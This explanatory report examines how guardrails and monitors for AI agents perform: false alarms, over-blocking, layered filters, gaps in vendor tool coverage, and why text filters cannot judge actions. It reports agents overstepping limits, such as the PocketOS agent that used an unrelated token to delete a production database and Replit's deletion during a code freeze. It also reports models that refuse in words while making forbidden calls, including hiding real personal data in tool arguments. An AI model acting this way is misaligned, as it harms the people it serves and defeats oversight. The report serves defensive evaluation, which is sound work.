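How much a wrong flag matters depends on what happens to flagged requests. If the filter in the table blocks every request it flags, it blocks 9,990 harmless ones. If employees spend two minutes reviewing each flag, they need about 365 hours to find 950 harmful requests. A wrong flag matters far less if it only triggers a second automatic check, like the classifier that follows Anthropic's probe.

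### Forty checks in one run

False alarms accumulate when an agent passes through many checks. If a harmless run includes 40 checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that no check interrupts the run is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About a third of harmless runs would therefore be interrupted at least once. To bring that down to 1% of runs, each check could wrongly flag only about one item in 4,000.

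Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If something in a customer's record triggers the filter, it may do so every time the agent reads it. The false alarms would then affect fewer runs, but those runs would be very hard to finish. Measured false-alarm rates can still be high. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which general-purpose monitors raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs and detected 70.1% of successful attacks.

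An evaluation of an agent's guardrail should therefore score whole runs as well as single checks. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as flagged if the guard flags any step in it. It reports Youden's J, which adds the percentage of unsafe runs flagged to the percentage of safe runs not flagged and subtracts 100. A perfect guard scores 100 and random guessing scores 0. The StepSafe guard scored 53.0, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open model. A score of 53 still means many errors. For example, a guard that flagged 80% of unsafe runs and 27% of safe ones would score 53.

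Another approach is to set a false-alarm budget for the whole run. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a computer. It adds up signs of risk over the steps and goes off when the total crosses a limit. With a budget of 10%, it went off in 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. These were failures to complete a task, not safety violations, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases would be similar.

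### Measurements of over-blocking

Some test sets contain harmless prompts that a crude filter would block. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, including a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench use prompts chosen to cause false alarms, so they usually overstate how often a filter blocks ordinary users. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of one guard model wrongly flagged between 6.1% and 15.4% of the queries in these two tests, but 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, which is still about one in 27 at the lowest rate.

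Commercial filters vary much more. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it does not name. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including some for AI systems, and so benefits if customers think the built-in filters are inadequate. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025. It used the same language model on each platform and set every filter to its strictest level. The malicious prompts had already succeeded against a model in earlier research.

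| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked on input, out of 1,000 | Malicious prompts blocked on input, out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 |

Platform 3 blocked two more malicious prompts than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, about 13% of the requests Platform 2 blocked would be malicious, compared with fewer than 1% of those Platform 3 blocked.

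Those estimates assume that Unit 42's prompts resemble a company's real traffic, but they may not. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions, so the bank might see far fewer and a tutoring service far more. Many operators would also choose a more lenient setting, and the suppliers have had more than a year and a half to change their filters. The model itself refused many of the malicious prompts that got past the input filters, so not every miss represents harm.

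With agents, researchers can also measure how much useful work a guardrail prevents. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share of adversarial steps that the agent handled correctly rose from 25.0% to 62.7%. However, the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 49% to 42%, and it refused wrongly in 58 of 300 runs. Whether the guardrail is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is attacked. If attacks are rare, the operator loses useful work on nearly every working day and seldom benefits from the added protection.

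Where a guardrail checks an agent's work can matter as much as which guardrail is used. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests agents that act through a physical or simulated body. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked at the perception stage and 18.4% when it checked at the planning stage. Agents completed fewer safe tasks when guardrails raised more false alarms.

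### Adding more layers

Since every filter misses something, companies often use several. The argument for doing so is that protection multiplies: if two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, both should miss only 1%. This holds only if they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same input:

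joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for filters with equal miss rates, 1 if both miss exactly the same requests. If both miss rates are 10% and ρ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 4.6%. The second filter still catches more than half of the harmful requests that the first misses, but the joint rate is over four times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

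Layers also add false alarms. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measurements of the separate layers.

Karne's study, from September 2026, looks for a weakness that filters share with the model they protect. A filter adds protection only when it stops a request that the model would have answered, but ordinary recall gives equal weight to stopping requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, which asked for the same thing but differed in how plainly they stated the harm. The model under test received every version eight times. Language models judged whether it complied, and two people checked a sample of the verdicts.

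The flip set consists of the requests that the model refused all eight times in their bluntest version but answered at least once in a softer one. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, the set contained 344 requests, and the best guard passed 153. For Qwen3-32B, it contained 470. The best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, passed 195 of those, and graders rated the model's answer harmful in 186 cases. Llama Guard 3 passed 422. Karne argues that the model and the guards tend to miss the same requests because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

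The guards in this study checked only the requests, and a filter on the answers might have caught some of what they missed. The requests were also single messages in English, and Karne switched off the models' extended reasoning. But the result shows that a guard's recall on a standard benchmark can greatly overstate how much protection the guard adds to a model that already refuses most of the same requests.

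Adding a second monitor helped little. On Gemma's flip set, the best pair let through 108 requests instead of 153, but it wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 at a looser threshold that wrongly flagged the same share. No pair did better than the best single monitor when Karne limited each pair to wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts in total, counting a flag from either monitor.

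Correlated failures explain only part of this. The best pair under the 1% limit let through 163 requests. If its two monitors had failed independently, it would have let through 149, which is hardly better than 153. The larger problem is that two monitors share one allowance for false alarms, so each must be less sensitive.

Better training improved detection far more than adding a second monitor did. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of some harmful requests, then tested it on other requests that the model had answered in their softest version. It caught 98% of them, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. After Karne added harmless requests in the same three styles to the training data, it caught 89% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.1% of the indirectly worded harmless ones.

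The case for layering is much stronger when the layers work in different ways. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
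|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the two judges missed 10.5% alone, and using even this pair together halved the misses. Combining the rules with the judge worked about as well as combining independent layers would. Using judges from different companies did not reliably make their errors more independent. A layer's own accuracy also didn't predict how much it would add to the whole system. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but when three judges also checked the same actions, the whole system missed exactly as many as before.

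Yang's result is weaker for unfamiliar actions. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing another. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two collections and 52.9% in the third. A layer that misses half of the dangerous actions cannot do much more than halve the number that get through, even if it is independent of the other layers. In general, filters do worse against people who adapt to them than on fixed test sets.

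Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled system. The bank would therefore run its own labelled messages and tool calls through all the filters together, and count the violations that every filter misses and the harmless runs that at least one filter interrupts.

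## Which parts of an agent's work the filters read

A guardrail's coverage is the set of data it inspects. Recall, precision and similar scores measure its accuracy only on that data. A filter with high recall still cannot catch a bad email if it never receives the emails an agent sends.

The share of all violations that a guardrail catches depends on both:

share of all violations caught = share that occur in the inspected data × recall on that data

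Suppose 100 violations occur at the bank in a month, 20 in the chat and 80 in emails the agent sends. A filter with 95% recall that reads only the chat catches 19 of the 100. A perfect chat filter would catch one more, while running the existing filter on the emails as well would catch another 76 if its recall is the same there.

### Messages and tool data on Bedrock

The bank's programmers can specify a Bedrock guardrail in each call to Converse, AWS's interface for conversations with a model. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, as of November 2026, the guardrail's filters then read the text of prompts and responses but not tool arguments, tool results or tool definitions (the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does). This limit applies to every filter the bank uses, including denied topics, content filters and the check for prompt attacks.

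The September 2026 version of AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* gives the example of a tool that writes files. If the model's call to the tool includes a customer's email address, the tool writes the address to the file unmasked.

Programmers can also narrow the coverage by marking part of a message for checking. The guardrail then ignores the unmarked parts, and it reads the system prompt only if they mark that too. AWS warns that the guardrail skips everything outside the marked blocks, but contradicts this in a later example, where it says that a word filter still reads unmarked text.

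The bank can check how many characters the guardrail read in a given call by turning on the trace, a record that Bedrock returns with the response. In AWS's example, the guardrail read 39 of 72 characters. The 39 match the length of a marked request for heavy metal songs, and the other 33 match an unmarked instruction to answer only with a list. Before relying on this count for an agent, the bank should find out whether the total includes tool data.

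What a guardrail checks can depend on the software that calls it. According to its documentation in September 2026, agentgateway, a program that passes requests between applications and models, includes a request check that sends tool results to the Bedrock guardrail by default, and tool arguments if the operator asks for them. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, reported in July that AWS customers could also use Bedrock's guardrails at the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls. An auditor therefore cannot tell which data the bank checks just from knowing that it uses Bedrock Guardrails.

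### One statement, two configurations

A customer writes, "Email me my statement for October." The agent calls the customer lookup, which in this example also returns the month's transactions. It then calls the email tool with the customer's address and the full statement, and tells the customer it has sent the email.

In the first configuration, the bank only names its guardrail in the Converse call. In the second, it adds the three checks from AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, as it read in August 2026. Strands is AWS's toolkit for building agents. The checks run on the customer's message before the model starts, on a tool's arguments before the tool runs, and on the tool's result before the model reads it.

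| Data | Guardrail in the Converse call only | With the three added checks |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's system prompt | Only if marked | Only if marked |
| Tool definitions | Not read | Not read |
| "Email me my statement for October." | Read | Read |
| Lookup arguments: the account number | Not read | Read |
| Lookup result: name, addresses and transactions | Not read | Read |
| Email arguments: the recipient and the statement | Not read | Read |
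| Email result: a confirmation | Not read | Read |
| "I've emailed your statement for October." | Read | Read |

The statement passes through the loop twice, once in the lookup result and once in the email, so a 3,000-character statement adds 6,000 characters. The first configuration reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply, 74 characters in all, and misses about 6,000 characters that contain nearly everything private or risky in this task.

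AWS's sample code for the second configuration checks only text arguments, so it would skip a refund amount stored as a number. Even if the code checked the amount, a text filter could hardly determine whether £500 is the right refund.

Applying the same filters everywhere could also break the task. The sample code discards a tool result whenever the guardrail intervenes, and Bedrock reports masking as an intervention. If the bank's personal-data filter were on, the code would probably discard the lookup result because it contains a name, and the customer would not get his statement. AWS lets programmers give each tool its own guardrail, so the bank could check lookup results for prompt attacks but not for personal data.

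### Foundry's inherited guardrails

Foundry's checks on tool calls and tool responses, which Microsoft announced in late 2025, were still in preview in June 2026. They work only with tools that support them. In April 2026, Microsoft listed eight kinds of tool that did, including Azure Functions, Bing search and tools that follow the OpenAPI standard. An operator can configure the checks for any other tool, but they have no effect.

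An agent and the model it runs on can have separate guardrails. According to Microsoft, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's rather than adding to it. Suppose the bank's security team sets up personal-data detection on the model, and a developer then gives the agent its own guardrail, with a stricter setting for violence and nothing on personal data. The agent now runs without personal-data detection, although nobody decided to remove it.

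The result of leaving a setting blank depends on the type of agent. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* covers agents that customers supply as their own packaged code. This is how the rules stood in June 2026:

| Type of agent | What the operator sets | Guardrail on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Foundry agent | Nothing | The model's guardrail |
| Ordinary Foundry agent | A guardrail for the agent | Only the agent's guardrail |
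| Hosted agent | Nothing | None |
| Hosted agent | The guardrail setting, but no policy name | Microsoft's default |
| Hosted agent | The guardrail setting and a policy name | The named policy |

A team that moves an agent from the first type to the second could therefore lose the guardrail without changing any filter. Microsoft suggests testing a hosted agent by sending a prompt that its policy should block and checking for an error that names the input stage. That test doesn't cover tool calls, so the bank would have to test those separately.

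Microsoft's guidance conflicts on spotlighting, a control that marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. According to Microsoft, Foundry's guided setup turns spotlighting on if the operator says the agent calls external tools. But in its overview of guardrails from the same month, Microsoft lists spotlighting as unsupported for agents and says that unsupported controls do not take effect. An operator who followed the guided setup might believe the agent had a protection it lacked.

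### Earlier messages and other agents

A filter can read every message but lack the context to assess it. In October 2026, Google Cloud's Model Armor still checked each message separately. If a customer writes "Yes, send it there", the filter checks that sentence without the earlier messages that show what "it" is and whose address the agent has just proposed.

This design has a privacy benefit. Google Cloud says that Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it after the check, so it does not create a second store of the bank's conversations. A filter that used the conversation history would have to store it or receive it again for each check.

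Model Armor can also screen tool calls and responses that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. According to Google Cloud, some MCP servers skip this screening, without writing an error or log, if Model Armor is not available in the jurisdiction where the request originates. In September 2026, Google Cloud listed several dozen products and identified only one, Unified Maintenance, for which the screening might be skipped.

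In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, whether a guardrail runs depends on its agent's place in a chain. As of November 2026, input guardrails ran only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that produced the final answer. Suppose the bank uses one agent to talk to the customer, a second to look up the records, and a third to write the reply. Input and output guardrails on the second agent will not run.

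Tool guardrails are the remedy, because they run every time an agent calls the tool the programmer attached them to. But they work only on function tools, which the programmer defines. In March 2026, OpenAI excluded its hosted tools and built-in tools such as the one that runs shell commands. In May, it added that tool guardrails do not cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another.

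OpenAI also publishes a library of ready-made guardrails. The October 2025 version checked for prompt injection before and after each tool call, but checked for personal data only in the agent's input and output. For the October statement, that would leave the personal data in the email unchecked, much like Bedrock's basic configuration.

### Unmasked copies in logs

Masking changes the text that the model or the customer receives, but the original can remain in logs. According to AWS, if the bank logs its model calls, the log's input field always contains the customer's original request, whatever the guardrail did. A separate feature of AWS's logging service can mask the log.

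The trace has the same problem, because it contains each value that the filter detected and the model's full response before masking. The bank has to keep the trace on to tell whether masking occurred, because Bedrock gives the same stop reason for masked and blocked responses. AWS advises customers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of their ordinary logs.

Testing a personal-data filter on Google Cloud can copy the data it is meant to protect into a log. Model Armor stores no content unless the customer turns on logging, but its inspect-only mode, which Google Cloud recommends for new filters, is useless without logs. Depending on the settings, these logs can include pieces of the text. A bank that tests the filter on real customers should therefore decide beforehand who can read the log and when to delete it.

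### The costs of wider coverage

Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the length of the text and the number of controls. The October statement needs two checks if the bank covers only the chat, and six if it also covers both tool calls and both results. If the delays add up, the extra checks raise the total from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, which few customers would notice. An agent that makes 40 tool calls would need 82 checks, which would add 4 to 8 seconds.

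AWS's sample code checks each text argument in a separate request, which may make it slower and can also reduce accuracy. AWS says its personal-data filter works better with plenty of context and advises against sending it single words or short phrases, but an account number in a lookup call is sent without any surrounding text.

Filtering more text costs more. Google Cloud charges for Model Armor by the token and counts about four characters as one token. The 74 characters of chat in the statement example therefore come to about 19 tokens. Including both copies of the statement brings the total to about 1,500 tokens, about 80 times as many.

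Long conversations can multiply the cost again, because an application normally sends the model the whole conversation each time, and a Bedrock guardrail reads all the text messages in it unless the programmers mark only part. The input check reads one message when a customer sends her first, three when she sends her second (her two messages and the agent's reply), and five when she sends her third. Over 20 customer messages, it reads 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 39 = 400 messages. If the bank marks only the newest message each time, the total is 20, but the guardrail can't use the earlier turns to interpret a question such as "Which of those two would you pick?"

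Applying filters to more of an agent's work also causes more false alarms, partly because there are more checks and partly because tool data differs from conversation. For example, if the bank runs its investment-advice filter on lookup results, a monthly payment to an investment platform on a customer's statement might trigger it, even though the customer has not asked for advice.

The damage from a false alarm depends on when it occurs. In Foundry, if a check blocks a tool call, the agent stops until the user writes again. If a check flags a tool's response, the agent also stops, but the tool has already run. If a check wrongly flagged the refund tool's confirmation, the customer would get his money but no message about it, and he might well ask for the refund again.

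Many chat applications stream a reply, displaying it piece by piece as the model writes it. On Bedrock, programmers can make the guardrail check each part before releasing it, which delays the text. They can also let the text appear while the guardrail checks it in the background, but then the customer may read a sentence before the guardrail rejects it. A late block might be tolerable for a rude remark, but it would be useless if the agent had just displayed another customer's address, so the bank should use the slower mode for any agent that can read customer records.

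### Microsoft's eight interception points

In June 2026, Microsoft proposed the Agent Control Specification (ACS), a common standard for placing these checks. Microsoft argues that companies now scatter their rules across prompts, application code and the hooks of particular agent toolkits, and must rewrite them when they change toolkits. With ACS, a company specifies in one file which policy applies at which point in the agent's loop.

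ACS defines eight interception points. The last column of the table gives a possible use of each for the October statement.

| Point | When the check runs | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent startup | Before the session begins | The agent has only the tools that the bank approved |
| Input | After the customer's message arrives | The message does not concern a denied topic |
| Before a model call | Before the model receives its context | The tool definitions have not changed |
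| After a model call | Before the software acts on the response | The response contains no abuse |
| Before a tool call | Before the tool runs | The recipient is the customer |
| After a tool call | Before the result returns to the model | The transactions contain no hidden instructions |
| Output | Before the customer sees the reply | The reply contains nobody else's data |
| Agent shutdown | Before the session closes | The record for auditors is complete |

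At each point, the program that runs the agent, called the host, sends ACS a snapshot of the situation. ACS can get evidence from a classifier or a language model, such as the probability of a prompt attack. It then applies the written policy and returns a verdict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, or transform (for example, by replacing the text with a redacted version). The host has to carry out the verdict because ACS cannot stop a tool.

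The snapshot can supply context that a text filter lacks. In Microsoft's example, an agent has permission to post on the messaging service Slack. This permission is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary but risky once the agent has read a confidential document. A policy can account for this if the snapshot records what the agent has read.

ACS keeps no memory between calls, so the host must include that history every time. If the bank's software leaves the lookup result out of the snapshot, the policy cannot compare the email's recipient with the address on record. The eight points allow wide coverage, but the actual coverage depends on which points the operator uses and what the host sends.

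Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* described version 0.3.1-beta of the proposal in June 2026, and Microsoft warned that details could change before the final release. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), has five checkpoints, while the technical documentation has eight.

By default, ACS leaves prompts, tool arguments and personal data out of its own activity records, and it returns "deny" if a check fails because of a software error. Some of Google Cloud's MCP servers instead let a request through when screening is unavailable. With ACS, a fault in the bank's check on the email tool would stop customers from getting their statements until someone fixed it.

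## Why safe text does not guarantee safe actions

Suppose the bank closes its gaps in coverage, so that its filters read every tool call as well as the chat. A harmful call can still get through, because the facts that make it harmful may appear nowhere in the text. The argument runs as follows:

1. A text filter's verdict depends only on the text it reads.
2. Whether an action does harm also depends on facts outside that text.
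3. Two tool calls can therefore have identical text and differ in harm.
4. The filter gives both calls the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Some guard models give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next, as Karne found with gpt-oss-safeguard. This variation is random, so it doesn't help the filter separate harmful cases from safe ones.

For example, a bank's agent might call the refund tool with the amount £25 and the reason "duplicate card fee". The bank's software fills in the account number, so the text of the call is the same for every customer.

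| Fact outside the call | The refund is right if | The refund is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The customer asked for it | Only an instruction hidden in a payment reference asked for it |
| State of the records | The bank took the fee twice | The bank took the fee once |
| Earlier steps | The agent has not refunded the fee before | The agent refunded the fee a minute ago and is trying again |

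Whether the bank can get the money back also matters, because it determines how much a mistaken refund costs, though not whether the refund was right.

### The minimum error

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 of these calls in a month, all with identical text, and 30 of them are unauthorized. A filter that reads only the call can pass them all, so that the bank pays 30 refunds it should not, or block them all, so that 970 customers don't get money the bank owes them. If it blocked one call in ten at random, it would on average stop 97 good refunds and still pass 27 bad ones.

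The best available filter passes everything, because that makes the fewest mistakes. Blocking everything would make sense only if a bad refund cost the bank more than about 32 times as much as a wrongly blocked one (970 ÷ 30).

The same reasoning gives a minimum for any mixture of calls. Sort the calls into groups with identical text, take the smaller of the two counts in each group, and add up the results:

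minimum errors = sum over all texts of min(harmful calls, harmless calls)

A better model or more training data can bring a filter closer to this minimum but not below it. More context can lower the minimum, because extra facts split a group of identical calls into smaller, less mixed groups. In the invented figures below, the filter first receives the customer's settled charges and then the pending ones too.

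| What the filter reads | Group | Authorized | Unauthorized | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The call | All calls | 970 | 30 | Pass | 30 |
| The call and settled charges | Two fees settled | 958 | 2 | Pass | 2 |
| | One fee settled | 12 | 28 | Block | 12 |
| The call, settled charges and pending charges | Two fees settled | 958 | 2 | Pass | 2 |
| | One settled, one pending | 11 | 1 | Pass | 1 |
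| | One settled, none pending | 1 | 27 | Block | 1 |

The minimum drops from 30 errors to 14 and then to 4. The two bad refunds left in the largest group might be ones that a branch had already paid in cash, which would not appear in any list of charges.

Extra information can make a real filter less accurate, whereas a perfect filter could ignore it and do no worse. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a whole policy instead of one rule at a time, its accuracy fell.

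### Deleting a record

The bank's agent submits a tool call to delete customer record 40718. The call is the same whether the deletion is useful or harmful. Removing a duplicate is useful, but deleting the only copy, or a record the bank's lawyers need for a dispute, does serious damage.

The damage also depends on whether anyone can restore the record. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that permission to call a tool does not mean a mistake can be undone. They set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent's account must be able to write it back without a person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version.

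Restoring even a complete backup can be the wrong way to undo an agent's action. In one experiment, restoring a saved file brought back the original text but erased work that someone else had added after the agent's edit. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the software set aside overlapping edits instead of merging them. A deletion that the bank could reverse at nine o'clock may therefore be much harder to reverse by noon, even though the agent's call is the same.

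### Paying a new recipient

A customer asks the agent to pay £1,800 to J. Reeves, whom she has never paid before. Reeves may be her plumber, or a fraudster who sent her a fake invoice. The customer asked for the payment in either case, so checking her authority does not rule out fraud.

The bank's records may help, for instance if other customers have reported the same account. But if Reeves opened the account last week and nobody has complained yet, the records won't show whether Reeves is the plumber or the fraudster, so even a filter with access to all of them would make some errors.

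Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete function does not by itself limit the consequences of a mistake. For example, if Reeves has already withdrawn the cash, recalling the payment may recover nothing.

### Calls that are harmless alone

The agent issues the £25 refund, but the confirmation never arrives, so it retries twice. Each call would be correct on its own, but together they pay the customer three times.

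A sequence of actions can also leak data. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a configuration file, converts the contents to another encoding and sends the result to a website. Programmers do each of these things every day, but if the file contains passwords, the steps together may amount to theft. A filter that looks for passwords would miss them in the third step because they are already encoded.

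Waghmare and Sufi tested how much remembering earlier steps helps a guard decide when to ask a person for approval. They replayed recorded agent runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in some of the tool results. A guard that only distinguished reading data from writing it caught 18 of 29 attack actions. A guard that also tracked whether the agent had already read data caught all 29, and asked for approval only nine more times across 1,209 harmless runs.

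All 11 extra catches came from treating a web visit as a way to send data out, since the address an agent requests can contain data. The 29 actions were also selected from 47 successful attacks, all on one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result is good evidence that history matters, but not that the guard would catch every attack.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

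The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found a mismatch in login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the production data on it in nine seconds.

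The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not show that it was the live one. Railway's system accepted the command as it would have from an engineer's script. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence, but nothing in the command would have corrected such a guess.

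On Railway's dashboard, a user had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and published his account before he knew whether he would get the rest of the data back. Railway later recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

A filter could have blocked the command by blocking all deletions, but it would also have blocked every legitimate clean-up of a test volume, the same problem as with refunds. Crane's project also had written rules against destructive commands, but they did not stop the agent.

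A similar accident had happened with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The customer later recovered the deleted records, which covered more than 1,200 executives. Here, too, whether the action was safe depended on the date and the choice of database. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a production database.

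### Danger that is visible in the text

Many harmful actions are recognizable from their text. A command to erase a computer's entire disk is dangerous in almost any setting, and so is an email that contains a customer's password. In the minimum-error formula, nearly every call in groups like these is harmful, so a text filter can classify them very accurately.

Yang's system, also called AgentTrust, supports this objection. Before each action runs, the system undoes common tricks for disguising commands, then checks the action against 170 rules. It gave the right verdict on 95% of Yang's own 300 scenarios and on 96.7% of 630 others, although Yang had already patched the rules using those 630.

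These scores are weaker evidence about calls like the £25 refund. Each of Yang's scenarios has one expected verdict, so the test favours actions that can be judged from their text alone. One possible verdict is "review", which sends a doubtful case to a person or a further check.

Text also becomes a weaker sign of harm when someone is trying to deceive the filter. A fraudster who wants a refund can get the agent to give "duplicate card fee" as the reason, deliberately matching the text of honest refunds.

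### Giving the filter more facts

A stronger reply, and a correct one, is that the filter doesn't have to judge the call in isolation, because the bank can also give it the customer's request, the account history and the relevant rule. The refund figures show how much this can help, but it remains uncertain how well a model uses those facts.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 pairs of cases in which the task and the proposed tool call are identical and one fact differs. In one pair, an agent is about to upload a file, and the policy permits the transfer in one case and prohibits it in the other. A filter that reads only the call will always get exactly one case in each pair wrong, so its accuracy is 50%.

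Six models received all the facts and had to allow or block each call. Their blocking rates imply average accuracies of 76% to 87%. They did best, at 92% to 97%, when the fact that differed within a pair was an explicit rule or requirement. They did worst, at 66% to 73%, when it was whether the action stayed within the agreed purpose, audience or consent. Two human reviewers both fully approved only 105 of the 120 pairs they checked, so the labels are imperfect, but not by enough to explain most of the models' errors.

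Context that arrives as text can also be false. A sender can write "my manager has approved this" without having approval, so the bank would have to look up the approval in a system that the sender cannot edit.

### When a model refuses and acts anyway

The model itself may not be a reliable second safeguard, because safety training that makes it refuse harmful requests in conversation does not necessarily stop it from carrying them out. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 53% of the unsafe calls when it acted as a judge, but made 89% of them when it continued the task itself.

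*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) looked for models that refuse in words while making a forbidden tool call. In February 2026, the researchers tested six models as agents in six fields, including finance, law and medicines, using mock tools that returned invented data. Each field had seven scenarios with a forbidden request, most of them including a jailbreak, and two with a legitimate request. The researchers used fixed program code to identify forbidden calls and pattern matching to identify refusals in the final answer. Varying the prompts and repeating the runs produced 17,420 usable results.

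One of the three system prompts told the model to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and to explain why it could not comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules. Even under this prompt, the model made a forbidden call and refused in its final answer in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with a forbidden request.

| Model, under the safety prompt | No forbidden call | Forbidden call, but a refusal in the answer | Forbidden call, with personal data in the answer |
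|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 7% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 6% | 22% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 4% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 7% | 32% |

Models made forbidden calls without refusing far more often than they refused in text and made the call anyway. But a refusal could still be a very poor sign of safety. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where it refused. In some runs, it wrote "[REDACTED]" in its answer but put the real social security number or password into the tool's arguments, so a personal-data filter on the answer would have found nothing to mask.

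The 219 cases are not all equally serious. The researchers scored the answer that followed the last call, so a model may have looked at the data first and then declined to reveal it. A late refusal limits the damage from a forbidden lookup but would not undo a refund. In about a third of all runs, fixed rules also blocked forbidden calls, so a model that "refused" in those runs may only have been reporting the block.

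Claude's lead also needs careful interpretation. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that, in tests of open-weight models, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a refusal in the same turn, before the model could have seen any result.

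### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs with and without tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and come in sets of three: a request in plain chat, the same request with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure or a jailbreak. Half the sets are harmful and half are harmless. The researchers counted how many of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools.

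| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the size of its gap. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often, but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large. Command R's low figure partly reflects how rarely it used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every such call was unsafe. Safety instructions narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

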